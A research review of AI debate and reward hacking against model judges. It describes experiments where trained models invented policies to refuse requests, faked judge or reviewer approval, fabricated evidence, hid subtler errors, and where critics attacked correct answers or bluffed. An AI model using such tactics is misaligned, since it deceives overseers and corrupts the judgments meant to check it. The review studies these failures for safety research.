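Matches between neighbouring checkpoints can't rule out every cycle. In a slow cycle, each new version would beat the opponents closest to it, which would look like steady progress. The early gains could in principle have come from such a cycle, though the proposer was also solving more problems correctly. Later in the run, a cycle would have to be so slow that its effects couldn't be distinguished from noise.

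The levelling off doesn't show that the debaters had reached best play either, since each checkpoint faced only opponents from the same run. The critic, at least, seems to have stopped well short of it. Kenton and colleagues trained the critic separately on a frozen model's solutions, this time using the correct answers. It learned to classify solutions as right or wrong reasonably well when rewarded for doing so, but improved only slowly when rewarded for bringing the judge to the correct verdict, perhaps because the judge's verdicts were too noisy or too hard to change. The critic therefore learned to recognise mistakes much more easily than to win by pointing them out.

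The critic's 100-word limit may also have held the debaters back, and learning both roles with the same weights may have made each harder to learn. Kenton and colleagues don't know why accuracy levelled off below what training on the correct answers achieved. A different judge or set of rules might let the debaters improve for longer, but they wouldn't necessarily become more honest.

Buhl and colleagues suggest a more demanding test, freezing the proposer and continuing to train the critic against it. A large fall in the proposer's win rate would show that the proposer had depended on the critic's weakness. Researchers could also freeze the critic and keep training the proposer. If the proposer then won much more often, they would still have to check whether a better critic could refute its new arguments, because exploiting the judge would raise the win rate just as obfuscation would.

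If the critic stops improving early or concedes too readily, training gives the proposer little incentive to make its false arguments harder to refute.

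## What reward hacking against judges shows when there is no opponent

A proposer whose critic rarely finds a fault is in much the same position as a model with no critic. Researchers have studied that simpler case for years. In their experiments, one model answers questions, a fallible judge scores the answers, and training reinforces whatever scores well. The results show which tricks a model learns when no opponent challenges its answers.

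### Early results

Developers who train chatbots on human feedback usually begin by training a reward model, which predicts how much people would like an answer. They then use its predictions as the reward. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, studied what happens when this training goes too far. To avoid the cost of asking people, they let a reward model with six billion parameters stand in for human opinion. They trained smaller reward models on its preferences, then trained a language model to score well with the smaller ones. The smaller models' scores kept rising. The large model's score, which counted as true quality, rose at first and then fell, roughly following

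R = d(α − β log d)

where R is the gain in true quality, d is the square root of the drift from the starting policy, and α and β are constants for a given reward model. True quality peaks at d = exp(α/β − 1), and further training makes the answers worse. Bigger reward models had a smaller β, so the peak came later. A drift penalty worked much like stopping early. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) notes that other researchers have since found the same rise and fall in training methods that use no reward model.

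Gao and colleagues thought their language models were too weak to actively manipulate a reward model, and warned that the curve might not hold for models that could.

Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, asked whether reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) makes errors harder for people to catch. They trained models to answer questions about long stories and to write programs. People had three minutes to judge each answer and ten minutes for each program. Training barely improved correctness, but people approved more of the outputs, including many more wrong ones.

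| Task and source of reward | Rise in approval | Wrong outputs accepted before training | Wrong outputs accepted after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stories, reward model for this task | 6.0 points | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Stories, general reward model | 9.4 points | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programs, two easy tests | 14.3 points | 29.6% | 47.9% |

Chandna, Fluri and Carroll (2025), in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, found serious faults in the story experiments. The reward models did not receive the story, and the model in training received such a short extract that 86% to 88% of the questions were impossible to answer from it. Training could therefore do little except make the arguments sound better. When they gave the full story to both the reward models and the model in training, and used a newer model that reasoned before answering, accuracy rose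 from 49% to 72% and the reward hacking disappeared. Accuracy stayed near chance when they used the newer model with the old extracts.

They reran only the experiment with the general reward model and didn't repeat the tests with people. They also criticised the programming experiment because about a third of the problem descriptions were cut off and a tight length limit may have encouraged dense, unreadable code.

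Debate assumes that the judge knows less than the debaters, so a judge who can't see the story fits that setting. It matters more that the model being trained can't see the story either. The figures in the table come from models that mostly couldn't learn the right answer and so had little to gain from honesty. Debaters might be in that position on the hardest questions, but not on questions they understand better than the judge does.

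### Judges that reason before scoring

A judge that thinks before giving a score might be harder to fool. Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, tested this on ordinary chatbot requests, which have no checkable answers. In place of a ground truth, they used scores from 0 to 9 given by gpt-oss-120b, a strong model from OpenAI, and trained smaller judges on about 164,000 of these scores. Some judges gave a score immediately, while others first wrote out their reasoning, which they had learned by imitating gpt-oss-120b. They then trained three small language models against the judges for up to 1,200 steps, and gpt-oss-120b scored the resulting models' answers to 1,000 new requests.

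With judges that scored immediately, the pattern from 2022 recurred. Most of the models eventually earned the top score from the judge they trained against, while gpt-oss-120b rated them lower and lower. Bigger judges delayed this decline but didn't prevent it. A drift penalty didn't prevent it either, at any of four weights between 0.001 and 0.1.

With reasoning judges of four and eight billion parameters, the scores from gpt-oss-120b also kept rising, slowly for the first 700 to 1,000 steps and then much faster. When the researchers read the answers, they found that one model, trained from Llama 3.1 8B, had learned to score well by refusing requests. Asked for an essay about which habits to change to become successful, it claimed that a platform policy forbade such writing. It made up the policy to fit the request and added what looked like a reviewer's note praising the refusal. The researchers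 inspected 100 of its answers and found the same strategy throughout.

The judge's instructions were already to look for answers designed to win a high score and to treat them as very poor. Liu and colleagues rewrote the instructions several times and added rules against this trick, but it still fooled gpt-oss-120b.

The trick also worked on Arena-Hard-V2, a standard benchmark in which a judge, here GPT-4.1, compares each answer with one from a fixed baseline model. The requests and the scoring method differed from those in training. The Llama model scored 89.6% on creative writing, ahead of Gemini 2.5 at 85.2% and close to OpenAI's o3 at 92.4%. On the benchmark's harder prompts, which include software and maths questions, it scored only 39.1%. The models trained from the other two starting points didn't do as well.

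In another experiment, Liu and colleagues rewarded each answer for beating other answers by the same model. The resulting Llama model scored 90.8% on creative writing and 86.2% on the harder prompts, where o3 scored 86.8%. It had learned to add requirements to its answers as if the user had asked for them. Its own answers met these requirements, and GPT-4.1 tended to mark rival answers down for missing them.

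Imitating gpt-oss-120b's reasoning was important. When the researchers trained reasoning judges only to match its scores, the language models learned tricks that gpt-oss-120b rated poorly. Training against a close imitation of a strong judge seems to have let the language models find that judge's weaknesses. But none of the training judges imitated GPT-4.1, so at least some of these weaknesses are common to different models.

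### Which kinds of exploit the models learned

The invented policy is an appeal to false authority. Other models learned to exploit surface features, such as length or strange strings. A few produced incorrect work with errors that were harder to find, which is the only one of these behaviors that resembles obfuscation.

Many of the experiments involve surface features of the model's output. *Gaia2* (2026) describes an AI agent that learned to put increasingly complex strings of code into its outputs, which overwhelmed the judge. A simple style check solved the problem, though the complexity might suggest obfuscation. Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, trained models on medical and science questions with judges that checked answers against a list of criteria, called a rubric. *A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning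 for Language Models* (2026) gives more figures from this work. About 90% of the rubric's weight rewarded an answer for including something, and the model learned to write longer answers with more claims, while factual correctness declined. Judges with the rubric preferred the trained model on 85.8% of prompts, but judges without it preferred the original model on 78.4%.

False authority can also take the form of invented evidence. Wei, Desai and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding and Reducing Misalignment in Persuasion Optimization*, trained a model to act as the prosecutor in historical trials from London's Old Bailey. It had a fixed list of evidence and three turns to convince a juror, played by another model. A sceptical juror started 10% confident that the defendant should be convicted. A prosecutor with four billion parameters raised this to an average of about 59% before training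 and about 96% after 100 training steps. Over those 100 steps, the number of invented claims per trial rose from about one to more than six, and nearly every trial contained at least one.

The best examples of hard-to-find errors come from Wen and colleagues. Before training, their model's arguments for wrong answers often contradicted themselves. After training, the arguments were more consistent and contained subtler mistakes about cause and effect. The model's wrong programs also had fewer separate functions and more tangled logic, so people relied on writing a few tests, which the programs passed. The researchers didn't count how often hidden mistakes, rather than invented evidence, misled people.

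These programs were still easy to refute. In one example, the trained model's program passed every test that the human evaluator wrote but only 26.8% of the dataset's own tests. A critic who could run three of the dataset's tests at random would have found a failure about 98% of the time. The human evaluators missed such failures because they had ten minutes and chose simple tests.

True but misleading statements can be harder to object to than false ones. *Machine Bullshit* (2025) measured how often people made poor decisions after talking to an AI shopping assistant. After feedback training, the harm done by selectively true statements nearly doubled, and they became the most harmful of the techniques studied. A critic that knows the missing fact can answer such a statement by supplying it.

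The studies count different things, so it is hard to say which kind of exploit is most common. Liu and colleagues found false authority in every answer they inspected from one model, Wei and colleagues found invented claims in nearly every trial, and Wen and colleagues give no rate for hidden errors. Lyu and colleagues planted the tricks themselves, so their counts don't show which kind is most common either.

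The trend during training is more informative than these totals. If optimisation naturally pushed models towards obfuscation, later errors should be harder to find than earlier ones. Mahmoud and colleagues sorted 53,447 cases in which a judge wrongly ticked off a criterion:

| What the judge got wrong | Share of cases |
|---|---|
| Accepted an answer that met only part of the criterion | 36.0% |
| Credited something the answer had left unstated | 34.6% |
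| Accepted something related but different | 29.4% |

Such errors grew from 39% to 65% of the newly credited medical criteria with a weak judge, but stayed between 15% and 21% with a strong one. The mix of errors hardly changed during training and was similar for both judges. This classification describes the judge's mistakes and only indirectly reflects the model's tactics, but it shows no sign of a shift towards better-hidden flaws.

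Wei and colleagues asked saved versions of the prosecutor whether its invented claims were true. Each version was better at rejecting claims from late in training than claims from early on, but later versions were worse than earlier ones at rejecting the same claims. This decline could be a problem for self-play, because a critic that shares the proposer's weights might lose some of its ability to notice fabrications as the proposer learns to persuade. Critic training might counteract this by giving the model practice at finding faults, which the lone prosecutor never had.

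### From a lone model to a pair of debaters

Debate training uses the same kind of gradient updates as these experiments, and often the same kind of judge. Wang and colleagues describe the judge's score as

score = true quality + bias + noise

where the bias covers everything that impresses the judge without making the answer better. Training can raise the score by increasing either quality or bias.

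Choosing a more accurate judge doesn't reliably help. Lyu and colleagues trained the same starting models against two related judges that were right about 97.9% and 93.3% of ordinary answers. On hard problems, models learned a trick for exploiting the more accurate judge in all three runs, compared with one of three for the other judge. A judge's accuracy on ordinary answers is a poor guide to how it will treat the unusual answers that training produces. There is no obvious reason why judges in debates would be immune to this.

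In debate, though, the critic earns reward by exposing the proposer's tricks. Suppose a trick raises the proposer's average reward by g when it goes unnoticed and lowers it by c when the critic exposes it, which happens with probability e. The average gain is

(1 − e) × g − e × c

so the trick pays only if e is less than g/(g + c). If g is 0.3 and c is 0.5, it stops paying once the critic exposes it more than 37.5% of the time. A critic with the list of evidence could easily reach that rate against the Old Bailey prosecutor. Even if it noticed each invented claim only one time in five, it would catch at least one of six claims in 74% of trials.

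This also limits what we can infer from the absence of obfuscation. Without an opponent, a model that can fool the judge with an invented policy gets no extra reward for an argument that could also survive an expert critic. In debate, a good critic makes the invented policy a losing strategy but doesn't reduce the reward for an obfuscated argument whose flaw it can't find, because e stays low. Adding an opponent could therefore increase the relative reward for obfuscation, though this matters only if the model sometimes produces obfuscated arguments.

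The calculation assumes that the judge stops accepting a trick once the critic exposes it. Liu and colleagues' result gives some reason to doubt this, since gpt-oss-120b kept accepting the invented policies even after the researchers rewrote its instructions to prevent it. A critic could be more effective than the rewritten instructions by pointing to a particular answer and saying that the policy in it doesn't exist, but Liu and colleagues didn't test that.

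The critic's reward also depends on the verdict, so it has the same incentive to trick the judge. The model that Liu and colleagues rewarded for beating rival answers learned to make the judge penalise those rivals, even though it never saw them. A critic reads the answer it is attacking and can invent a fault to suit it. In terms of the formula above, debate adds a second bias that works against the proposer:

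score = true quality + proposer's bias − critic's bias + noise

If both debaters are equally good at exploiting the judge's biases, the effects cancel and quality decides the verdict. But a proposer that stopped exploiting those biases while the critic continued would lose more often, even with correct answers. Both debaters therefore have a reason to keep exploiting the judge, and the proposer's first answer, the part developers would use, may contain tricks that served only to offset the critic's.

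Experiments are needed to show which of these effects is stronger. Kenton and colleagues found that a model without an opponent quickly learned to exploit its judge, while debate kept the judge's verdicts accurate for much longer, provided they limited the length of the critic's objections. A simpler test would be to show gpt-oss-120b the refusals from Liu and colleagues' model along with a critic's short objection that the policy they cite does not exist. If the scores stayed high, an opponent would offer little protection against that exploit. If they fell, researchers could repeat the test with false objections to honest refusals, to find out whether the judge was checking the critic's claim or just believing whoever spoke last.

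## What models have learned when trained to win debates

A critic can stop a proposer from exploiting the judge, but training gives it just as much incentive to exploit the judge too. Several training experiments give some idea of which effect is stronger. In the 2023 and 2024 experiments, researchers told the debaters which answer to defend, so training could change only how they argued. Two experiments from 2026 let the proposer choose its own answer. In both, the proposer's answers became more accurate, and the critic learned to attack correct answers.

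### Debates about a hidden text

The early experiments all used QuALITY, a set of questions about long passages that Guan and Hou later used to test prover-estimator debate. The debaters could read the passage, and each defended one of two answers. The judge couldn't read the passage and had to rely on their arguments and quotations. Accuracy was the share of debates that the correct side won, usually with two copies of the same model on opposite sides.

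Radhakrishnan (2023) used reinforcement learning to train debaters based on Claude 2, as reported in *Anthropic Fall 2023 Debate Progress Update*. Each debater wrote one argument without seeing its opponent's, and its reward was the margin by which the judge preferred its answer. The judge was also trained, using the correct answers. After 50 steps, the judge's accuracy on new questions had risen from 73.1% to 77.7%, while a judge that saw no arguments stayed at about 67%. The debaters became more convincing, but stronger debaters didn't clearly make the judge more accurate, so much of the gain probably came from training the judge.

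In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (2024), Khan, Hughes and colleagues used best-of-N sampling, with N up to 16, instead of training their debaters. They also had some debaters revise their arguments after criticism. With the strongest debaters, AI judges chose the correct answer 76% of the time, compared with 48% when they saw no debate. Human judges were correct 88% of the time, compared with 60% without a debate.

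The researchers also gave each debater an Elo rating, the measure of skill used in chess. Debaters had higher ratings when they defended the correct answer, and this advantage was larger for more persuasive debaters. When a single model argued without an opponent, selecting for persuasiveness helped wrong answers more than right ones. These results are good evidence for debate, but they come from a setting where debaters could prove their quotations were genuine, because a program checked them against the passage. Khan and colleagues expect that without this check, a debater with the wrong answer could make up a different story.

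In *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy*, Arnesen, Rein and Michael (2024) fine-tuned Llama 3 8B on transcripts of earlier debates, then had it debate itself. At each turn they sampled two speeches for the same side and trained the model to prefer the one that left the judge more confident in that side. The trained model won 67% of its debates against other versions of itself, up from 31% before self-play training, and the judge's accuracy rose by 4 percentage points. The model also quoted almost twice as many words from the passage under debate. A model trained to persuade the same judge without an opponent quoted less and repeated itself more, and its success carried over less well to a different judge.

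The debaters showed little sign of refuting each other. The judge was right about 77% of the time after a debate, and 75% of the time after reading two sets of speeches whose writers had not seen each other's arguments. Single-turn debates, which left no chance to reply, worked as well as two-turn debates. If refutation barely affects the verdict, a debater gains little from an argument that is hard to refute. Arnesen and colleagues say that stronger models might still discover obfuscated arguments.

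### Better answers and a harsher critic

In one of the 2026 experiments, which Kenton and colleagues discuss alongside their own, the proposer chose its own answer, so it could learn to give better ones, unlike a debater with an assigned answer. The researchers trained Qwen3-30B, an open model, as both proposer and critic on the harder problems in a standard collection of competition maths. The judge was the weaker Llama 3.1 8B in some runs and an untrained copy of Qwen3-30B in others. In the short format, the proposer gave a solution and the critic attacked it. The longer format added a reply from the proposer and a final reply from the critic.

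The proposer's accuracy on new problems rose in every run. With the weaker judge, both debate formats did better than training without a critic and worse than training on the correct answers, as the researchers had expected. With the stronger judge, all the methods did about equally well, probably because this judge could tell right solutions from wrong ones almost perfectly at the start.

After about 50 training steps in the longer format, the weaker judge began to reject many more correct solutions. The stronger judge did too, but more slowly and to a lesser extent. The critic had learned to condemn every solution as incomplete or inadequate, in harsh, emotional language. In the longer format, it also learned to tell the judge at first that the solution looked right, then declare it wrong in the final turn, when the proposer could no longer answer.

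The proposer kept improving even while the judge rejected its correct answers. This was possible because training compares each answer's reward with the average for that problem, so right answers only had to earn more reward on average than wrong ones. Suppose, for illustration, that the judge at first accepts 80% of correct solutions and 20% of wrong ones, and later accepts 30% and 10%. The advantage of being right shrinks from 0.6 to 0.2, but training still favours correct answers. If the critic got the judge to reject every solution, the advantage would disappear and the proposer would have nothing to learn from.

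A critic like this also gives the proposer little reason to obfuscate. It attacks sound and unsound arguments in the same way, so hiding a flaw more carefully doesn't protect the proposer unless the critic starts looking for flaws.

The researchers blame the critic's behaviour on the rules, which gave it more reward whenever the judge rejected a solution, even a correct one, and let it speak last. They suggest penalising the critic when the proposer can show that an objection is spurious, or having both sides make their final statements at the same time. They don't know whether fixes like these would keep working or whether subtler tricks would replace the old ones. They also warn against relying too much on the gains in accuracy, because the reported results come from one random seed and they put more work into the prompts for debate than into those for the comparison without a critic.

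Critics that haven't been trained to win seem to behave better. In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal), the critic could agree or disagree with each answer. In the three pairings where debate helped, judges accepted wrong answers 7 to 10 percentage points less often than when they heard only the proposer, and rejected correct answers about as often. This suggests that the spurious critiques came from the reward, not just from asking a model to act as critic.

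### Gemini with and without an opponent

Kenton and colleagues trained a more capable model on harder problems. The proposer and critic started from a Gemini 2.5 Flash-class model, and the judge was the smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, which they did not train. The problems resembled those in the American Invitational Mathematics Examination, a competition for strong school students. The judge could solve about 67% of the test problems by itself. The proposer started slightly below that level and soon passed it, so a weaker model supervised a stronger one for most of the run.

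Each side's reward was its share of eight verdicts, minus a penalty if a critique was too long. The researchers used the correct answers only for measurement, except in one comparison run where a correct final answer earned 1 and a wrong one earned 0.

To track the judge, they used the Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC):

MCC = (TP × TN − FP × FN) / √((TP + FP)(TP + FN)(TN + FP)(TN + FN))

Here TP is the number of correct answers the judge accepts, TN the number of wrong answers it rejects, FP the number of wrong answers it accepts, and FN the number of correct answers it rejects. A perfect judge scores 1, and a judge whose verdicts are uncorrelated with the truth scores 0.

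A judge can have fairly high accuracy even when it accepts most wrong answers. Suppose 70 of 100 answers are correct, and the judge accepts 63 of these and rejects 21 of the 30 wrong ones. Its accuracy is 84%, and its Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC), which measures how well its verdicts match the correct ones, is 0.61. Now suppose the proposer learns a trick, and the judge accepts 69 of the correct answers but rejects only 3 of the wrong ones. Its accuracy falls only to 72%, but its MCC falls to 0.20. Kenton and colleagues count a falling MCC during training as reward hacking.

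Without a critic, the judge's MCC fell steadily, and the proposer's reward kept rising even as its accuracy peaked and then declined. With a critic, the MCC stayed stable for much longer, and the proposer's accuracy held up after its peak.

| Source of the proposer's reward | Peak accuracy on new problems |
|---|---|
| Judge, without a critic | 72.6% |
| Judge, after a critique | 74.7% |
| Correct answers | 77.3% |

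Debate closed about 45% of the gap between training with the judge alone and training on the correct answers. The researchers estimated a 99.9% probability that debate's peak was really higher, but they say this is overconfident because it treats several attempts at one problem as independent. They did only three runs without a critic, four with one, and one on the correct answers.

Debate would also help a developer more than the difference in peak accuracy suggests. A developer without the correct answers can't see when accuracy has peaked, so they can't know when to stop training. Training too long without a critic lowers accuracy, which mostly doesn't happen with debate.

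### Fake reviews from the proposer

The proposer trained without a critic learned to write comments in its solutions as if they came from the judge or a critic. It did this in about 90% of its outputs by 30% of the way through training, and in almost all of them by 60%. It also wrote with great confidence, relied on shortcuts and sometimes declared that a problem was flawed.

In one published example, the proposer was given a puzzle about a secretary who always types the letter on top of a pile. The boss delivers nine letters in order during the day, and letter 8 has been typed by lunch. The task is to count the orders in which the secretary might type the remaining letters. The proposer reasoned that each of the first seven letters either is or isn't still in the pile, which gives 2⁷ = 128 possibilities, and that letter 9 always comes next. It then added imaginary reviews in which the critic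 could find no flaw and the judge found the argument simple and correct. It wrote "Easy win" and answered 128, which the judge accepted.

A critic could have explained the mistake in a sentence. Letter 9 might have been typed before lunch, or it might arrive after the secretary has typed some of the older letters. If k of the first seven letters remain, there are k + 2 possible orders, not one, and adding these up over every possible set of remaining letters gives 704.

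The judge made the proposer's task easier by checking less and less. Its replies shrank from about 3,000 words to 500 over the run, and it often just repeated the proposer's steps.

Kenton and colleagues also tried two ways of helping the judge without a critic. In the first, the judge chose between two solutions. The proposer learned to exploit the judge even faster, because the judge's preferences depended on things other than correctness. In the second, the proposer had to write its solution in short numbered steps, which should have made mistakes easier to find. But accuracy peaked lower than in ordinary training, and the proposer eventually exploited the judge more severely.

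When the researchers trained on only a fifth of the problems, the model rewarded for correct answers did much worse on new problems than on the ones it had practised. The model rewarded by the judge showed a smaller gap in reward between practised and new problems. Kenton and colleagues suggest that a judge makes similar mistakes on many problems, while mathematical skill is more specific to the problem. This helps explain why exploits spread so easily, and it fits the argument that training finds judge exploits first because one exploit can work across problems.

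### What the critic changed

Late in training, the proposer trained with a critic no longer used the tricks of the proposer trained alone, except that it still took shortcuts and occasionally declared a problem flawed. The critic often conceded at first but rarely did later. Its objections to skipped steps and unjustified claims convinced the judge. Its quibbles about a problem's wording, such as whether the numbers had to be real, sometimes won a vote or two but seldom the debate.

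In one debate, the proposer had to find the smallest possible value of a product of two quantities that add up to 8. It answered about 15.86, but the true minimum is about 15.97. The proposer had found a lower limit for one of the quantities and assumed that the quantity could reach it. The critic objected, in fewer than 100 words, that it couldn't, because a cubic equation would then have only one real solution instead of three. The judge spent a long time trying to solve the whole problem and failed, but it confirmed the critic's point and ruled against the proposer.

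The proposer's answer was plausible and wrong by less than 1%, and the judge couldn't have corrected it alone. The critic found the flaw and reduced the dispute to something the judge could check, which is close to what Irving and colleagues hoped for in 2018.

The critic was less helpful in a debate about a sequence of logarithms. The proposer's solution was correct, but the critic claimed it contradicted itself about what counts as a geometric sequence. The judge reworked the algebra and dismissed the objection. In both debates the judge checked the critic's claims, which the weaker judge in the Qwen3 experiment apparently didn't do when the critic became more forceful. The critic also spoke last in most of the Gemini runs, so speaking last doesn't seem to be enough to ruin a debate if the judge is good.

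### Why the critiques had to be short

These results depend on the word limit that stopped the critic from winning by length alone. Kenton and colleagues got similar accuracy with limits of 50, 100 and 150 words. At 150 words the critic became more aggressive and sometimes dominated, though this didn't reduce the proposer's accuracy.

Although their main result favours debate, Kenton and colleagues conclude that "hacking the judge is probably the default result" of debate training with current models, unless developers restrict the players. Their experiment therefore shows what debate can do after some adjustment. They could see the judge's verdicts getting worse because they had the correct answers. A developer working on questions without known answers would find it harder to tell which adjustments were needed.

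The 100-word limit on critiques may also leave a critic too little room to explain a subtle error to a judge who is weaker at maths. The proposer's solution had no such limit, so a proposer could in principle write one too complicated to rebut in a short critique. This would favour obfuscation, but the researchers report that the proposer took shortcuts late in training and don't report that it buried its mistakes in long arguments.

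### A weaker judge and a chance to reply

To see how much debate depends on the judge, Kenton and colleagues also trained debaters with the usual prompts but with the weakened judge from their tests of dishonest prompts. This judge could barely solve the problems on its own and had to rely on the debaters.

Without a critic, the proposer quickly exploited the judge with lines such as "The judge is convinced". Adding a critic helped, even though the critic relied mostly on bluffs and invented quotations, which easily swayed the judge. The critic's valid objections were mostly about mistakes in copying.

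Letting the proposer reply to the critique improved the weakened judge's verdicts. The judge's MCC was highest with a critique and a reply, lower with only a critique, and lowest with neither. The proposer's accuracy followed the same order, and with the reply it nearly matched the accuracy under the normal judge without a reply. In preliminary tests with the normal judge, the reply had brought no benefit, presumably because there was less to correct.

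The proposer's replies were not much more restrained than the critiques. The proposer also used bold type and capitals, and accused the critic of misconduct. Yet the judge paid more attention to the mathematical details after reading the replies. Perhaps each debater's rhetoric partly offsets the other's, so the judge focuses more on the maths.

Arcadia Alignment saw something similar with best-of-N sampling. Where selection led to judge exploits, adding rounds of debate reduced them. But in the Qwen3 experiment, the longer format gave the critic a chance to turn against the proposer at the end. An extra turn seems to help when it lets someone answer a false accusation, and can do harm when it gives the critic a last turn that nobody can answer. The experiments differ in too many other ways to be sure of this.

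### Knowing the answer and getting the judge to accept it

The critic's reward stopped rising fairly early in the main Gemini runs, but not because the critic couldn't recognise mistakes. When Kenton and colleagues trained it separately with the correct answers, it learned to tell right solutions from wrong ones far more easily than it learned to convince the judge of the truth.

The rewards for these two tasks aren't directly comparable, and persuading the judge is harder because it also involves another model. But the critic evidently had information that it couldn't get the judge to believe.

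A stubborn or noisy judge may be only part of the reason. Kenton and colleagues also point out that persuading the judge of the truth differs from ordinary debate. A critic rewarded for the correct verdict has to defend the proposer when the proposer is right, whereas the critic in their debates earned more by attacking every time. An attack can succeed without being true, so attacking may be easier to learn.

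This is discouraging for debate whichever explanation is right, because debate relies on a critic turning its knowledge into an argument the judge accepts, and that was the difficult part. Debate also gives the critic an incentive to bluff, even when it has found a real mistake, if the bluff is more likely to convince the judge.

### Whether any of this was obfuscation

Neither debater can find the flaw in an obfuscated argument at reasonable cost. The tricks that debaters and lone proposers learned in the 2026 experiments, by contrast, are mostly easy to answer:

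| What the model did | How an opponent could answer it |
|---|---|
| Proposer wrote fake approval from the judge or critic | Point out who wrote it |
| Proposer skipped steps or declared the problem flawed | Ask for the missing step, or solve the problem |
| Critic wrote very long objections | Show that they don't affect the answer |
| Critic invented quotations | Compare them with the solution |
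| Critic condemned a solution without naming an error | Ask what the error is |
| Critic agreed at first and attacked at the end | Point out the change, if given another turn |

None of these depends on a flaw that nobody can find, so they are judge exploits. A critic could in principle obfuscate too, by arguing that a correct solution is wrong. But 100 words leaves little room for a long argument with one hidden flaw.

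One of the critic's tactics is related to the obfuscated arguments problem, but here the critic casts doubt on a sound argument. Kenton and colleagues wrote an alternative prompt instructing the critic not to admit that a solution looked right just because it had found no mistake, since mistakes are hard to isolate and it might have missed one. The critic was to direct the judge to the most important part of the solution instead. In one debate with the weakened judge, a critic facing a correct solution did much the same, asking the judge to look carefully at a derivative that was right, but the proposer's reply was enough to settle the matter. An honest critic who suspects an obfuscated argument would have little else to say. Barnes and Christiano had warned that a dishonest critic could cast doubt on a sound argument in this way, and a judge who learns to ignore such warnings will also ignore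 the justified ones.

The shortcuts are the least clear case. When a late proposer skipped a step and reached a wrong answer, the critic often noticed the gap, but some wrong solutions must have got past both the critic and the judge. Kenton and colleagues don't say how many, or whether the critic looked for the errors and failed to find them. They acknowledge that they don't fully understand which exploits debate prevents. Their results therefore don't demonstrate any obfuscated arguments, but a few could be among the proposer's remaining mistakes.

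Obfuscation could explain why the critic could recognise wrong solutions but struggled to convince the judge, since it might have known a solution was wrong without being able to find the faulty step. But recognising that a solution is wrong doesn't show whether the critic could find that step, and a stubborn judge would produce the same result even if the critic could. The solutions also came from a model that hadn't been trained against the critic, so if their flaws were hard to find, debate training wasn't the cause.

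## Whether the experiments could have detected obfuscation

The 2026 experiments produced a lot of bluster but no clear case of an obfuscated argument. How much this counts against obfuscation depends on how likely the experiments were to reveal it. Suppose someone starts out 50% confident that training produces obfuscation. Seeing none should lower their confidence to 9% if the experiments had a 90% chance of revealing it, but only to 47% if they had a 10% chance.

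In a 2025 discussion under his and Brown-Cohen's post on prover-estimator debate, Irving said he thought experiments since the original debate paper had been "too underpowered in various ways to detect the problem" of obfuscated arguments. As a result, he said, too little empirical work had got into the details. He hoped to see more debate experiments with people and to build datasets that probe obfuscated arguments.

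Barnes agreed. She wanted well-informed, well-trained judges to engage deeply with each debate, and researchers to ask whether those judges reach the correct answer "with very high reliability". Researchers often ask instead whether debate beats some baseline by a statistically significant margin. Detecting a small margin takes many debates, so each one has to be cheap and shallow. An experiment needs about 7,000 debates per group to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise in accuracy from 75% to 77%, but only a couple of dozen per group to detect a rise from 60% to 95%. Irving replied that this high standard had set Barnes's human experiments apart from some of the later ones.

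A high standard also makes rare failures harder to overlook. If debate raises a judge's accuracy from 70% to 80%, a dishonest strategy that wins one debate in fifty can easily go unnoticed among the remaining errors. The OpenAI team wanted judges to be right more than 90% of the time, so it kept investigating their mistakes. But Barnes's standard reduces the number of debates needed only while judges still err often. To be 95% confident that a judge errs less than 1% of the time, researchers need about 300 debates without an error.

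### Tasks with short refutations

Many of the tasks in these experiments rarely produce false answers with hard-to-find flaws. A single quotation may settle a debate about a hidden text. *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (2023), which tested debates between people about such texts, warns that on some questions the best arguments on both sides might be too complex for the judge, leading to a stalemate. Questions about a story seldom need such complex arguments. A critic can refute a wrong program, however tangled, with one input on which it fails, and a wrong rule for a grid puzzle with an example that doesn't fit.

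Competition maths leaves more room for a hidden flaw, but the judge in the Gemini experiment could ignore the argument and solve about two thirds of the problems itself. Kenton and colleagues point out that their rules sometimes required this, because the judge had to rule on the final answer alone, and a flawed solution can still end in the right number. Even after the critic exposed a flaw, the judge might have to work out the answer independently. This removes some of debate's advantage, which is that the judge should need to check only one small point. It also makes obfuscation less useful, because hiding a flaw in the argument doesn't help when the judge works out the answer another way.

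A judge able to solve a problem doesn't always do so, though. The same judge accepted wrong answers that came with fake reviews when there was no critic.

The judge's knowledge can also make a method of supervision look better than it is. Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, in *Confirmation Bias*, reanalysed earlier work that seemed to show benefits from a simple method. They suggest that the evaluators may have been answering questions themselves when they knew the answer. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026) argues that researchers must therefore account for what judges believed before the debate. The task in that paper's experiment involved no multi-step reasoning, so debaters had no long argument in which to hide a flaw.

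### Limits on the debaters

In the Gemini experiment, the 150-word cap on critiques left the critic little room to obfuscate but didn't restrict the proposer's solution.

Limits on reasoning can cause false alarms about obfuscation, because a critic that misses a flaw might have found it with more reasoning. To save money, Arcadia Alignment ran its debaters without hidden reasoning. Its critics often started listing flaws before they had worked out where the real one was, then withdrew several of them. By the time a critic found a real flaw, the judge no longer trusted it. The Qwen3 experiment limited the model's reasoning to 768 tokens (words or pieces of words). Kenton and colleagues think the researchers set this limit because the model could already solve most of the problems.

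Obfuscation might also develop only if both debaters keep improving against each other over long training, which may not have happened in these runs. Radhakrishnan reported results after only 50 steps, and in the longer Gemini runs both debaters seemed to stop improving well before the end.

The debate format also affects whether an experiment can detect obfuscation. *Investigating the limits of free-form debate as a scalable oversight strategy* (Tan, Tsyplenkov and colleagues, 2026) examines debates without a fixed structure. Obfuscation is hard to isolate in such debates because, as Barnes and Christiano observed, a dishonest debater has many other tactics.

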